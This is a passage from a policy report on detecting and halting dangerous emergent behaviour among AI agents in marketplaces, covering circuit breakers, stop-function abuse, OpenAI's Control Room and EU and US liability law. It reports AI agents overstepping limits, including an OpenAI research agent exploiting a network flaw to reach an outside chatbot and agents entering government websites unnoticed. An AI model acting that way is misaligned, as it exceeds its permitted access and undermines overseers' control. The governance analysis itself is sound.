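After a halt, the system would automatically refer the anomaly for analysis. Full activity could resume once someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. Taken literally, this rule could keep a market closed for years, since researchers were still arguing about the 2010 flash crash nine years later. A practical version would probably need a deadline, after which activity would resume in stages unless someone could justify a longer halt.

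All of this is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds. They also assume a market insulated from the open internet, where every agent has a registered owner. An open marketplace has no such boundary, so if one operator paused activity, agents could move elsewhere. It would also be difficult to decide which activity is essential. A hospital's order for medicine clearly qualifies, but the agent handling customs three steps down the chain may have no information showing that its work is for a hospital.

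Some limits apply to individual agents and don't need a market operator. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on narrower authority than it received and obtain fresh authorisation at each step. Refusing authorisation would then stop the work at its next step. Limiting the length of delegation chains would also help. With three levels instead of five, the earlier example would involve 39 agents, and about 5 would carry on after a cancel message. A deployer can impose these limits on its own agents today, but not on agents run by others.

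### Setting a threshold without a price

Each proposed trigger can have an innocent explanation. Transactions rise before Christmas, and a better model will improve benchmark scores without any new collaboration. Frequent checks lead to more false halts. A breaker that checks the market every minute and is wrong 0.1% of the time would cause more than 500 a year.

One approach is to set the threshold according to what the response costs. Let *C* be the cost of a halt and *H* the harm it would prevent if the alert were real. On average, the halt is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds *C*/*H*. Suppose *H* is $5 million:

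| Response | Cost | Chance of real danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on a few agents | $500 | 0.01% |
| Pause of one part of the market | $50,000 | 1% |
| Pause of the whole market | $2,000,000 | 40% |

In the earlier example of a monitor, about 0.9% of alerts were real. That share is easily enough to justify a rate limit, slightly too low to justify a local pause and far too low to justify a general pause. This is a good argument for tiers, but the figures are invented, and *H* would be very hard to estimate for a capability that nobody expected.

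Operators could also set thresholds for particular jobs instead of the whole market. Nobody knows how many agents a marketplace should normally contain, but a purchase of forty dishwashers shouldn't need 363 of them. A deployer could limit the money, time and number of agents a job uses, and require a person's approval to exceed those limits. Before letting any breaker act automatically, an operator could run it for a few months without halting anything and count how often it would have stopped honest work. Neither method would catch a dangerous combination of two agents that stayed within the limits.

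### What a wrongful halt costs

A halt affects everyone who relies on the agents, including people who have never heard of the marketplace. An accidental outage at OpenAI on 11 December 2024 gives some idea of the disruption. All of the company's services failed or slowed badly, and they took more than four hours to recover fully. Developers who had built products on OpenAI's models lost service along with ChatGPT users. New software for monitoring the company's own systems caused the outage, so a safeguard can itself cause a halt.

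Stopping in the middle of a job can be worse than not starting it. The café chain might have paid for its dishwashers but not yet booked the freight, leaving the machines in a foreign warehouse that charges by the day. According to *Airlock*, neither A2A nor MCP provides a way to roll back a task. CrewAI can replay a task from a saved point, but it reruns every later step, so a careless restart could order another forty dishwashers.

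Restarting everything at once is also risky. In March 2026, an internal scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued actions at the same time, which reduced its models' capacity and caused about half an hour of errors and delays. A market that reopened after a long pause might face a similar rush. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe ways to resume activity after an unnecessary interruption, but nobody has shown how to do this across companies.

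### How an outsider could abuse a stop function

A way to stop other people's agents would be valuable to a competitor or a blackmailer. A2A offers some protection, because clients can reach only the tasks they have permission to access. An attacker would have to steal a credential, or take over an agent higher up the chain and use that agent to cancel everything it had delegated.

When a client connects to an MCP server over the web, the server must treat a lost connection as a cancellation. This avoids work that nobody is waiting for, but it also lets anyone who can break the connection cancel the request without a credential.

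Attackers could also trigger automatic breakers on purpose. A seller could flood its competitors' part of a market with transactions on the busiest day of the year so that the breaker paused it, or file false complaints until an operator revoked a competitor's credentials. A breaker that limited only the accounts sending the flood would be harder to exploit than one that paused the whole area, provided the operator could tell the attacker's accounts from the victims'.

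The permission to stop agents should also be separate from the permission to run them. According to *Cancel Agent Task*, a documentation page for the agent platform Agno, cancelling a task on deployments that use limited permissions requires permission to run agents. An operator that wanted to give an outside safety team an emergency stop would therefore have to let the team start agents too.

Requiring two people to approve every halt would reduce abuse but slow the response. A reasonable compromise might be to let one person order a short, local halt and require more approvals to extend or widen it. Signed records of each order would make abuse easier to investigate.

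### What one owner can do in 35 seconds

Stopping agents is much easier when they all belong to one company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which covers the company's research work, including training and evaluation.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and refuses, so the stop doesn't rely on agents passing messages to each other. This can take up to 35 seconds because permission checks are saved, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.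 An agent therefore can't escape control by disabling the system, but a saboteur who disabled it could stop a great deal of research.

An operator that can stop an agent quickly may still be slow to decide to do so. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and added barriers in two independent layers. This is close to the restart rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose, and OpenAI could follow it without anyone else's agreement.

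Control Room stops model output, so it can't recall a message that an agent has already sent. An equivalent for open marketplaces would still be a great improvement on cancel messages, but every model provider in a chain of agents would need to recognise the same job and refuse to continue it. The café chain's purchase might involve four providers that use different account names and share no identifier for the task, and one of the agents might run on a model that its owner downloaded.

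## Whom does present law hold responsible?

When agents from different firms cause harm together, present law can often make at least one of the firms pay, especially if someone is physically injured. The law hardly ever requires anyone to find out beforehand what such agents can do together, and it gives nobody a general power to stop them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for autonomous agents' actions. Courts and regulators therefore have to apply rules written for a single model, product or firm.

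### An accident with a switchboard

Suppose a café's freezer loses power, and the owner tells the café's AI agent to get it running before the food spoils. The agent has no access to the building's electrics, so it searches a public registry and finds two other agents. The first belongs to the building's management company and gives tenants temporary access codes for shared equipment. The second belongs to a controls company and operates switchboards remotely for anyone with a valid code. The café's agent gets a code from the first and passes it to the second, which switches the circuit on.

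A self-employed electrician who had switched that circuit off to work on the wiring suffers serious burns. The accident also ruins equipment in the shop next door and closes the café for a week.

Each firm built its own agent. The café and the controls company use one provider's model, and the management company uses another's. Assume that every firm had met the specific legal requirements that applied to it. The café was a tenant and the code was valid, so each agent's checks passed. No agent could have switched the circuit on alone, because the café's agent had neither the code nor the connection, the management company's agent couldn't operate switches, and the controls company's agent had no code. Switching it on was an emergent capability of the group that came from combining the agents' access.

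| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who must look for the capability? | Who must stop it? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Model provider, for its own model | Model provider; the Commission can restrict a model | Fines only, no compensation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | System provider, for its own system | Provider and deployer, for their own system | Fines only, no compensation |
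| EU Product Liability Directive | From 9 December 2026, for newer products | Nobody | Nobody | Makers of defective products |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large model developers, for catastrophic risks | Developers, under their own published plans | Penalties only |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large model developers, for severe harms | Developers, under their own published plans | Penalties only |
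| US agency and negligence law | In force | Nobody specifically | A firm that a court orders to stop | Firms whose carelessness caused the harm |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Deployer | Deployer | Left to existing law |
| Allied cyber agencies' guidance | Voluntary | Deployer | Deployer | Left to existing law |

### EU duties on the two models

The European Commission has confirmed that the AI Act covers AI agents, although the Act doesn't define the term, according to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems built on those models, and deployers. In the switchboard case, each of the three firms is both the provider and the deployer of its own agent.

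The strictest duties now in force fall on the two model providers, if their models count as posing *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to test such a model, protect it against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

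Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, so a provider can't ignore what agents do with it. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice for these models, which goes further than the article. According to Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the code lists collusion and poor coordination among the tendencies providers should test for, and mentions techniques for keeping "ecosystems" of agents safe.

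But a test of one model's tendencies can't reveal an ability that exists only when several agents interact. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked separately. The experiment concerned deliberate misuse, in which an adversary divides a task between models. It shows that the danger of combining models is foreseeable in general, which matters for liability, but neither provider would have learned about access codes and switchboards from it.

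Article 55 would probably not cover the accident for another reason. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's advanced capabilities and its large-scale effects, and one injured electrician is far below that scale. Even if the same thing happened in thousands of buildings, the danger would come mainly from the permissions the firms gave their agents, since almost any competent model could have passed on the code.

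The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In this case, such an order would cut off every other business using the model, and the three firms could rebuild their agents on a different one. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) approves of how European rules follow an action from provider to deployer to human overseer, but notes that the duties on frontier models still centre on the model.

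### High-risk duties that don't yet apply

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern *high-risk systems*, which include AI used to sort job applications, score exams, decide who gets credit or keep critical infrastructure safe. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

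The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A firm that launches an agent in November 2027 could therefore keep supplying the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption may be short-lived, since firms update their agents often, but somebody will have to decide which updates count as significant.

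A few rules do apply to ordinary agents now. The Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, but none are relevant here. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A, points out that this rule does not cover an agent that communicates only with another machine. Neither the management company's agent nor the controls company's agent had to disclose anything to the electrician, because the electrician never interacted with either.

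#### Would the group count as one system?

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to assess the reasonably foreseeable risks of its system and design it so that a person can interrupt it. A deployer will have to monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which is the closest the Act comes to a duty to look for emergent capabilities.

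All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and the three agents probably aren't high-risk. Electricity supply is listed as critical infrastructure, but one building's switchboard is unlikely to qualify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends largely on the *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that markets an agent for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses too. That could bring many general-purpose agents under the rules, perhaps including the café's.

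The draft guidelines also stop a company from escaping the rules by splitting a system into parts. If linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, such as choosing which job applicants to interview, regulators will assess them as one system. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception for parts that are truly separable and do only procedural or preparatory work. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, calls the guidelines a useful early sign of how the Commission will supervise the rules, though they are still a draft and won't be binding.

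The single-system approach works well when one firm plans the whole arrangement. Nugteren objects that it misses agents under separate control whose combined effect serves no high-risk purpose. In the switchboard case, nobody designed the group, its purpose was to save some frozen food, and it existed for a few seconds. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues more broadly that a fixed intended purpose suits agents poorly because they find new ways to reach a goal while they work. It concludes that the Act has no clear way to attribute the emergent behaviour of a composite system.

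One possible way to name a responsible party is through Article 25, under which anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. A regulator might argue that the café did this to the other two agents by combining them. Holding the firm that assembled the group responsible would be sensible where that firm chose the agents, but harsh on a café owner who only asked for a working freezer. The rule would also apply only if the resulting system was high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

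#### Contracts with strangers

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any firm that supplies a tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must cover the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. Free, open-source tools offered to the public are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule.

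This rule suits a manufacturer that chooses its suppliers months in advance, but an agent may find a tool in a public registry and start using it within a second. If the rule applies to such tools, the agent could use only those whose suppliers had already agreed to its provider's terms or accepted standard terms automatically. That would turn much of the open marketplace into a federated one. If regulators decide that a tool found during a task isn't part of the system, the agreement won't cover the agent's connection to that tool, which nobody has tested.

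*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's first compliance task is to inventory all of its agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. It concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Applying this conclusion would keep the most open-ended agents out of high-risk work but wouldn't help with groups of low-risk agents.

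The registry's operator has few duties under the Act. It isn't a provider or deployer of the agents it lists, and it probably isn't a distributor, because it gives out addresses rather than the agents themselves.

#### Who would report the accident?

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Digital Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, so the reporting duty seems to cover no systems for now.

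Even later, the reports could be hard to piece together. Model providers report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems generally report to national authorities. If the three firms' agents were high-risk and supervised in different countries, one accident could produce reports to three national authorities and, if it was serious enough, two more to the AI Office. Each firm would report what it had logged. The management company might report only that a genuine tenant had received a valid code. Nugteren concludes that no authority would receive a complete account, and adds that the draft guidance on Article 73 gives researchers and members of the public no way to report what they notice.

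The Digital Omnibus reduces this division only where one company makes both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. In those cases the AI Office generally supervises the system as well. Its powers to demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines would help it investigate a group of agents with one owner. The three firms rent their models from other companies, so national authorities still supervise their agents.

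Incident reporting is also poor outside Europe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### What the electrician could claim from 9 December

The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but it doesn't compensate anyone. People who are harmed can claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or first put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product for *no-fault liability*. Software supplied as an online service also counts as a product. Under no-fault liability, the electrician would have to prove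 an injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

A product can be defective even if its maker broke no specific rule. It must be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it, including those connected to it. This makes the directive better suited to combinations than anything in the AI Act. The controls company seems the most exposed to liability, since people can reasonably expect a remote switchboard service to check why a circuit is off before turning it on. The management company's agent may also be defective if it gives out codes without checking the maintenance schedule.

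The directive also makes such cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the company proves otherwise. When several makers are liable for the same damage, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them, and the makers then divide the cost among themselves.

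A maker can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although some countries may restrict this defence. A company might use it for a capability nobody had predicted, but the defence will weaken as evidence about combinations of agents accumulates. It is already weak for an access code and a switchboard, because electricians have long known why they lock a switch in the off position.

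The model providers could be liable as makers of a component, but only if the model was defective, and here it did what the firms asked. A registry would be liable only if it presented the agents so that consumers thought it was supplying them. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer might owe nothing even if the harm could not have happened without their tool.

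The other losses in the case fall outside the directive. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or lost income that doesn't result from an injury. The shop next door and the café would have to sue under national contract or negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessly used AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

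### Catastrophe laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it reserves its main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing *catastrophic risks*, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

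Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The switchboard accident falls far below this threshold.

SB 53 limits the developer's responsibility for combinations by excluding harm that a model causes together with other software if the model didn't "materially contribute" to it. Suppose agents from twenty firms jointly disabled a hospital network. Each developer could say that its model had only written an ordinary message or looked up an address. A regulator could reply that planning the work was a material contribution. That might well be true of the model that coordinated the group, but it would be harder to argue for the others.

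Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act places its duties on the companies that develop the largest models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires anything of the café, the management company or the registry.

Federal law adds little. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company's unfair or deceptive practices, usually after they have affected customers. A broker that gives an algorithm access to the stock market must check the algorithm's orders before they reach the market, but no comparable federal rule covers a registry or an agent that issues access codes.

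### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In ordinary US agency law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for someone else. A computer program doesn't qualify, and courts treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. The café therefore can't escape responsibility by saying its software was an independent agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about fares.

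Contract law reaches the same result. Under rules adopted in nearly every US state, two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If the café's agent agreed to pay for remote switching, the café would normally owe the money.

A business is liable for what its employees do at work, but usually not for the carelessness of an independent contractor. The controls company is more like a contractor than an employee of the café. To make the café pay for that company's mistake, the electrician would generally have to show that the café itself was careless, for example because it let its agent hire any stranger it found. In a longer delegation chain, the original principal would be even less likely to pay.

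Contracts can also shift risk. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that software providers have in some settings made users responsible for managing risks, even when the users have little practical control. The controls company's standard terms might make the café, rather than the company, bear any loss. The electrician never accepted those terms and could still sue, but the café might end up paying.

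### Voluntary guidance from Singapore and the cyber agencies

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can do before deploying them, keep named people accountable, use technical controls and inform users. According to Nugteren, it recognises that interactions between agents can create system-level risks, and that one agent's mistake can spread quickly to others. The framework is voluntary, and organisations remain responsible for their agents under existing law.

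Australia's cyber security agency and allied agencies, including those of the United States and Britain, issued joint guidance on agentic AI in 2026. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks, giving agents only the access they need, monitoring them and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. This guidance is voluntary too. The report by Reid and colleagues has even less legal force and makes no policy recommendations.

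Following either document could have prevented the accident. The management company might have kept electrical equipment out of its automatic codes, or asked the building's caretaker to approve the request. But both documents advise organisations about their own deployments, and neither makes anyone responsible for a group of agents with unrelated owners.

Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. A court deciding whether a company was careless may look at what official bodies recommended at the time. A company that ignored widely published advice to require human approval would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

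### Does liability already reach every deployer?

Arguably, no new law is needed, because the law already attributes an agent's actions to the person or firm that chose to deploy it. If firms expect to pay for accidents, they will limit their agents, keep records and avoid dangerous partners. Insurers will charge careless firms more. A general rule also adapts to unexpected capabilities, whereas a regulator must describe a danger before writing a specific rule.

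Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether its system caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much others were to blame.

One part of causation is easier to prove here than is often assumed. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The electrician would have been safe if the café hadn't asked for power, the management company hadn't issued a code, or the controls company hadn't used it, so each firm's action was a factual cause. The same is true whenever a group's capability depends on every member. Causation is less clear when members are interchangeable. If two management companies had sent working codes at the same moment,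 either could say that the accident would have happened without its code. US courts can instead ask whether each contribution was a substantial factor in the harm.

Finding out what happened is harder. Nugteren cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which an advanced AI system identified the agent that had caused a group to fail 53.5% of the time, and the step where the failure occurred 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the failure logs, and marked 15% to 30% of the cases as uncertain. A civil claimant generally has to show that something is more likely than not, so 53.5% accuracy would only just be enough by itself.

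The researchers also had the complete logs, while the electrician would have to get them from three companies. If there is an 80% chance of obtaining usable records from each, the chance of obtaining all three is only 51%. A single missing record might not ruin the case, since the switchboard's log would probably lead to the controls company, but it could leave the other two firms unidentified. If the missing record belonged to an anonymous agent or a foreign company that had closed, the electrician might have nobody to sue for that part.

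The hardest issue in a negligence case is likely to be whether anyone was careless. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose the management company issues 100,000 codes a year, and one of them leads to a $500,000 injury. The expected harm is $5 per code, so skipping a suitable $1 check would be careless. But before the first accident, the company may not have known that any agent could combine its codes with remote switching. If so, it would have estimated the expected harm at close to zero. Negligence law therefore deals better with repeated accidents than with a capability that appears for the first time.

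Older cases offer some help when a claimant can't tell which of several defendants caused an injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't fired it. Both hunters had been careless, so the case wouldn't help against three firms that had all taken reasonable care. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a closer case, a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder, and the same court made all the doctors and nurses who had been responsible for him explain what they had done. But they had all looked after the same patient in one hospital, and a court might hesitate to demand the same of firms that built their software independently.

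In California, if the electrician did prove carelessness, any liable firm could have to pay all the medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the compensation for pain. The café's lost trade would be harder to recover from the others, because US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. Losses from the leaked supplier contract in the earlier example would be hard to recover for the same reason, unless a contract or trade-secret law covered the leak.

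The argument for relying on existing liability law is fairly strong when someone is physically injured and at least one firm made an identifiable mistake. It is much weaker for financial harm, for long chains, and for groups in which everyone behaved reasonably. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, and that no single actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of the system. Making a deployer pay for harm gives it a reason to be careful, but doesn't show it what other firms' agents can do.

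Liability is also a slow way to halt a capability. The electrician's case could take years, and in the meantime another tenant's agent could find the same two agents in the registry and ask them to switch on another circuit. The firms might also settle in private. A judge could order the controls company to change its agent, but the order would bind only the parties to the case and people acting with them.

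## Who should detect and halt emergent capabilities?

To prevent another switchboard accident, someone would need the job of looking for dangerous combinations of agents and the power to break them up. Four tests help compare the candidates: whether they can see the combination, whether they can stop it, whether they gain or lose by acting, and whether anyone can hold them to account if they act badly or fail to act.

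Whoever has this job must pass every test. Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had an alert and owned every agent involved, but stopping them would have interrupted its own evaluation, and staff let the evaluation run.

### Deployers

Every agent has a deployer, even in a marketplace with no operator. Reid and colleagues list who can act on each risk they describe, and the deployer can act at every tier. In an open environment, it can confine its agent to narrow tasks and a few harmless tools. If it wants a more versatile agent, it can set a policy on which strangers the agent may deal with, what stakes and checks are required, and when the agent should withdraw. Under such a policy, the café's agent could buy a freight quote from an unknown agent but couldn't give one an access code. Deployers also have a reason to be careful because they may have to pay for any harm that results.

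However, a deployer sees only its own part of a combination, and caution can lose it business. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare agents to a fleet of 100 fishing boats that hears a radio warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with all the fish. Fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. Similarly, if checking unfamiliar agents adds $3 to the cost of a job that normally makes a $2 profit, a deployer that checks loses $1 on every job, while competitors that don't check still make $2.

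Tomašev and colleagues fear a race to the bottom for this reason. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. In the example, the certificate would have to add at least $3 to the price. They admit that costs and risks are hard to estimate in advance for complex tasks. A legal duty on every deployer would also remove the disadvantage, if somebody enforced it. Enforcement would be hardest against individuals. Reid and colleagues point out that people who run personal agents such as OpenClaw approve their own use and have no compliance department to object.

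It therefore seems reasonable to require deployers to limit their agents, keep records of what they do and stop them promptly when told to. Most deployers couldn't meet a requirement to discover what their agents could do together with strangers' agents.

### Model providers

Only a few companies provide the most capable models, and each can stop agents that belong to thousands of deployers. These companies also have more expertise than a café or a building manager. In the switchboard accident, one provider supplied the models for two of the three firms, so it had some chance of noticing an access code pass from one to the other.

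Providers don't always notice what their own agents do, though. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI's agents got into websites run by the SEC and the US Commerce Department without the company noticing. A provider that can miss this is likely to miss an ordinary-looking exchange between two customers' agents. To look for such exchanges, it would have to inspect confidential text, and it would lose a customer each time it wrongly closed an account.

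It is also unclear who would make a provider act. Görgen describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The laws described in the previous section go further, but they mostly concern a provider's own model.

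A more realistic duty for providers would be to act on somebody else's finding. If a supervisor identified a dangerous job and ordered it stopped, every provider involved would have to stop generating output for it. Providers wouldn't need to understand the whole combination of agents or decide whether stopping the job was worth the lost revenue. They would need a shared, reliable way to recognise the job, which they don't yet have. The order would also have no effect on models that people had already downloaded.

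### Marketplace and registry operators

Tomašev and colleagues would rely heavily on marketplace design. An agent could enter only after its owner had proved a legal identity, and the same rule would apply to any agents it created. The agent would have to pass safety tests, including tests of its resistance to attack, and retake them as they improved. It would also register a role, such as "data analyst", which would determine the tools and information it could use.

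These admission rules apply to individual agents, but another part of the design addresses combinations. The operator would divide the market into sections with barriers between them. For example, an agent in the section for running code could reach one in the section for data access only through a slow, monitored gateway. An operator could similarly separate agents that issue access codes from agents that operate equipment, so the café agent's request would have gone through a gateway before the circuit came on.

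The operator would only need to recognise that access codes and electrical equipment are risky together, rather than foresee that particular group. A market with 20 sections has 190 pairs to consider, whereas 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. The approach would still miss dangers within a section and combinations that nobody thought risky, and too many gateways would make the market slow to use.

Operators could also require joint testing. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies in a federated marketplace agree to put their agents into a shared test environment and see the results. This would partly answer the objection that no company can test other companies' agents.

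The main weakness of relying on marketplace operators is that they usually earn fees from agents' activity, so they lose money when they stop it. Stockbrokers had the same conflict of interest, and regulators dealt with it by making them responsible for the orders they let through. A similar rule would give marketplace operators a reason to refuse risky agents.

But such a rule can't work in an open marketplace, which has no operator to apply it to. A registry can remove a listing, but it can't stop agents that already know one another's addresses. Registries may also grow too fast for people to review. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

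### Payment networks

Tomašev and colleagues propose making payment depend on good behaviour, since a payment network can reach agents in many marketplaces at once. A *smart contract*, a program that releases money automatically under agreed conditions, could forbid an agent from using certain data or exceeding a limit on computing power. Simple programs can't check whether a complicated job met such conditions, so an AI judge from an independent body would decide. A failed check would block the payment and alert overseers.

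They also consider a tiny charge for every interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests that flooded Anthropic's job queue would have cost $2,400, while a purchase that took 100 messages would cost ten cents. The charge would discourage floods of requests without much affecting ordinary trade, but it would not prevent a dangerous combination that needs only two messages.

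A more basic objection is that agents can combine dangerously without any payment between them. A building's management company might give tenants access codes for free, and the leaked supplier contract passed through a free translation tool. A payment network that looked for dangerous groups using payments alone would miss both. It would be more useful for freezing an account after someone else had found the danger. Card companies already block suspected fraud and answer to financial regulators, so freezing these accounts would be a modest extension of what they do. This requirement would be harder to impose on x402, where wallets and facilitators may be in different countries.

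### A public supervisor

A public authority could demand records from every firm in a delegation chain and order all of them to stop, and it would lose no fees by doing so. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The electrician could if a supervisor had power over all three firms.

Hadfield and Clark (2023) explain in *Regulatory Markets* that governments find this hard because of a *technical deficit*. Legislatures and regulators can't turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to technical standards bodies, which creates a *democratic deficit* because many of the details are value judgements. For example, deciding how much honest trade to interrupt to prevent one serious injury is a political decision, even if engineers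 express it as a threshold.

Officials' own incentives may also lead them to halt a market too late, at least until a scandal makes them more afraid of failing to act than of acting by mistake. Businesses that lose money from a mistaken halt will complain at once, but when a halt prevents an accident, nobody knows who would have been hurt.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several independent overseers with the authority to monitor markets, investigate incidents and intervene. These would be trained and certified professionals with clear routes for escalation, and certified software would help them keep up. They would need protection from manipulation by the agents and from information overload. Having several overseers makes it less likely that one timid or corrupt official can let a danger continue. But if any one of them can order a halt, false halts become more likely, so the rules would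 have to specify which halts need a second overseer's agreement.

### Insurers

Tomašev and colleagues would let agentic markets require insurance, with premiums that depend on an agent's role and tasks. Suppose an agent that uses access codes has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $500,000 injury. An insurer must charge at least $50 a year to cover that risk. If checking the maintenance schedule cuts the risk by 80%, the minimum premium falls to $10, so the deployer saves money with any check that costs less than $40 a year. The insurer also gains from prevention, unlike most of the other candidates. It could keep agents with poor controls out of the market by refusing to cover them.

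However, insurers mostly learn about harm from claims. If five insurers share the market equally and firms choose among them at random, the same insurer would cover all three firms in the switchboard accident only 4% of the time. Insurers could pool their claims, but the pool would contain only combinations of agents that had already hurt someone. A new capability has no claims history, so insurers would have to guess the premium.

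Many losses could also occur at once. In the example, 10,000 such agents would pay $500,000 a year in premiums, enough to cover one injury. If a flaw in a widely used model caused 100 injuries in a week, the insurer would owe $50 million. It could cap its cover, but then the worst cases would be uninsured. Insurance looks most useful for familiar accidents, where it would reward precautions that firms might otherwise skip.

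### Licensed private regulators

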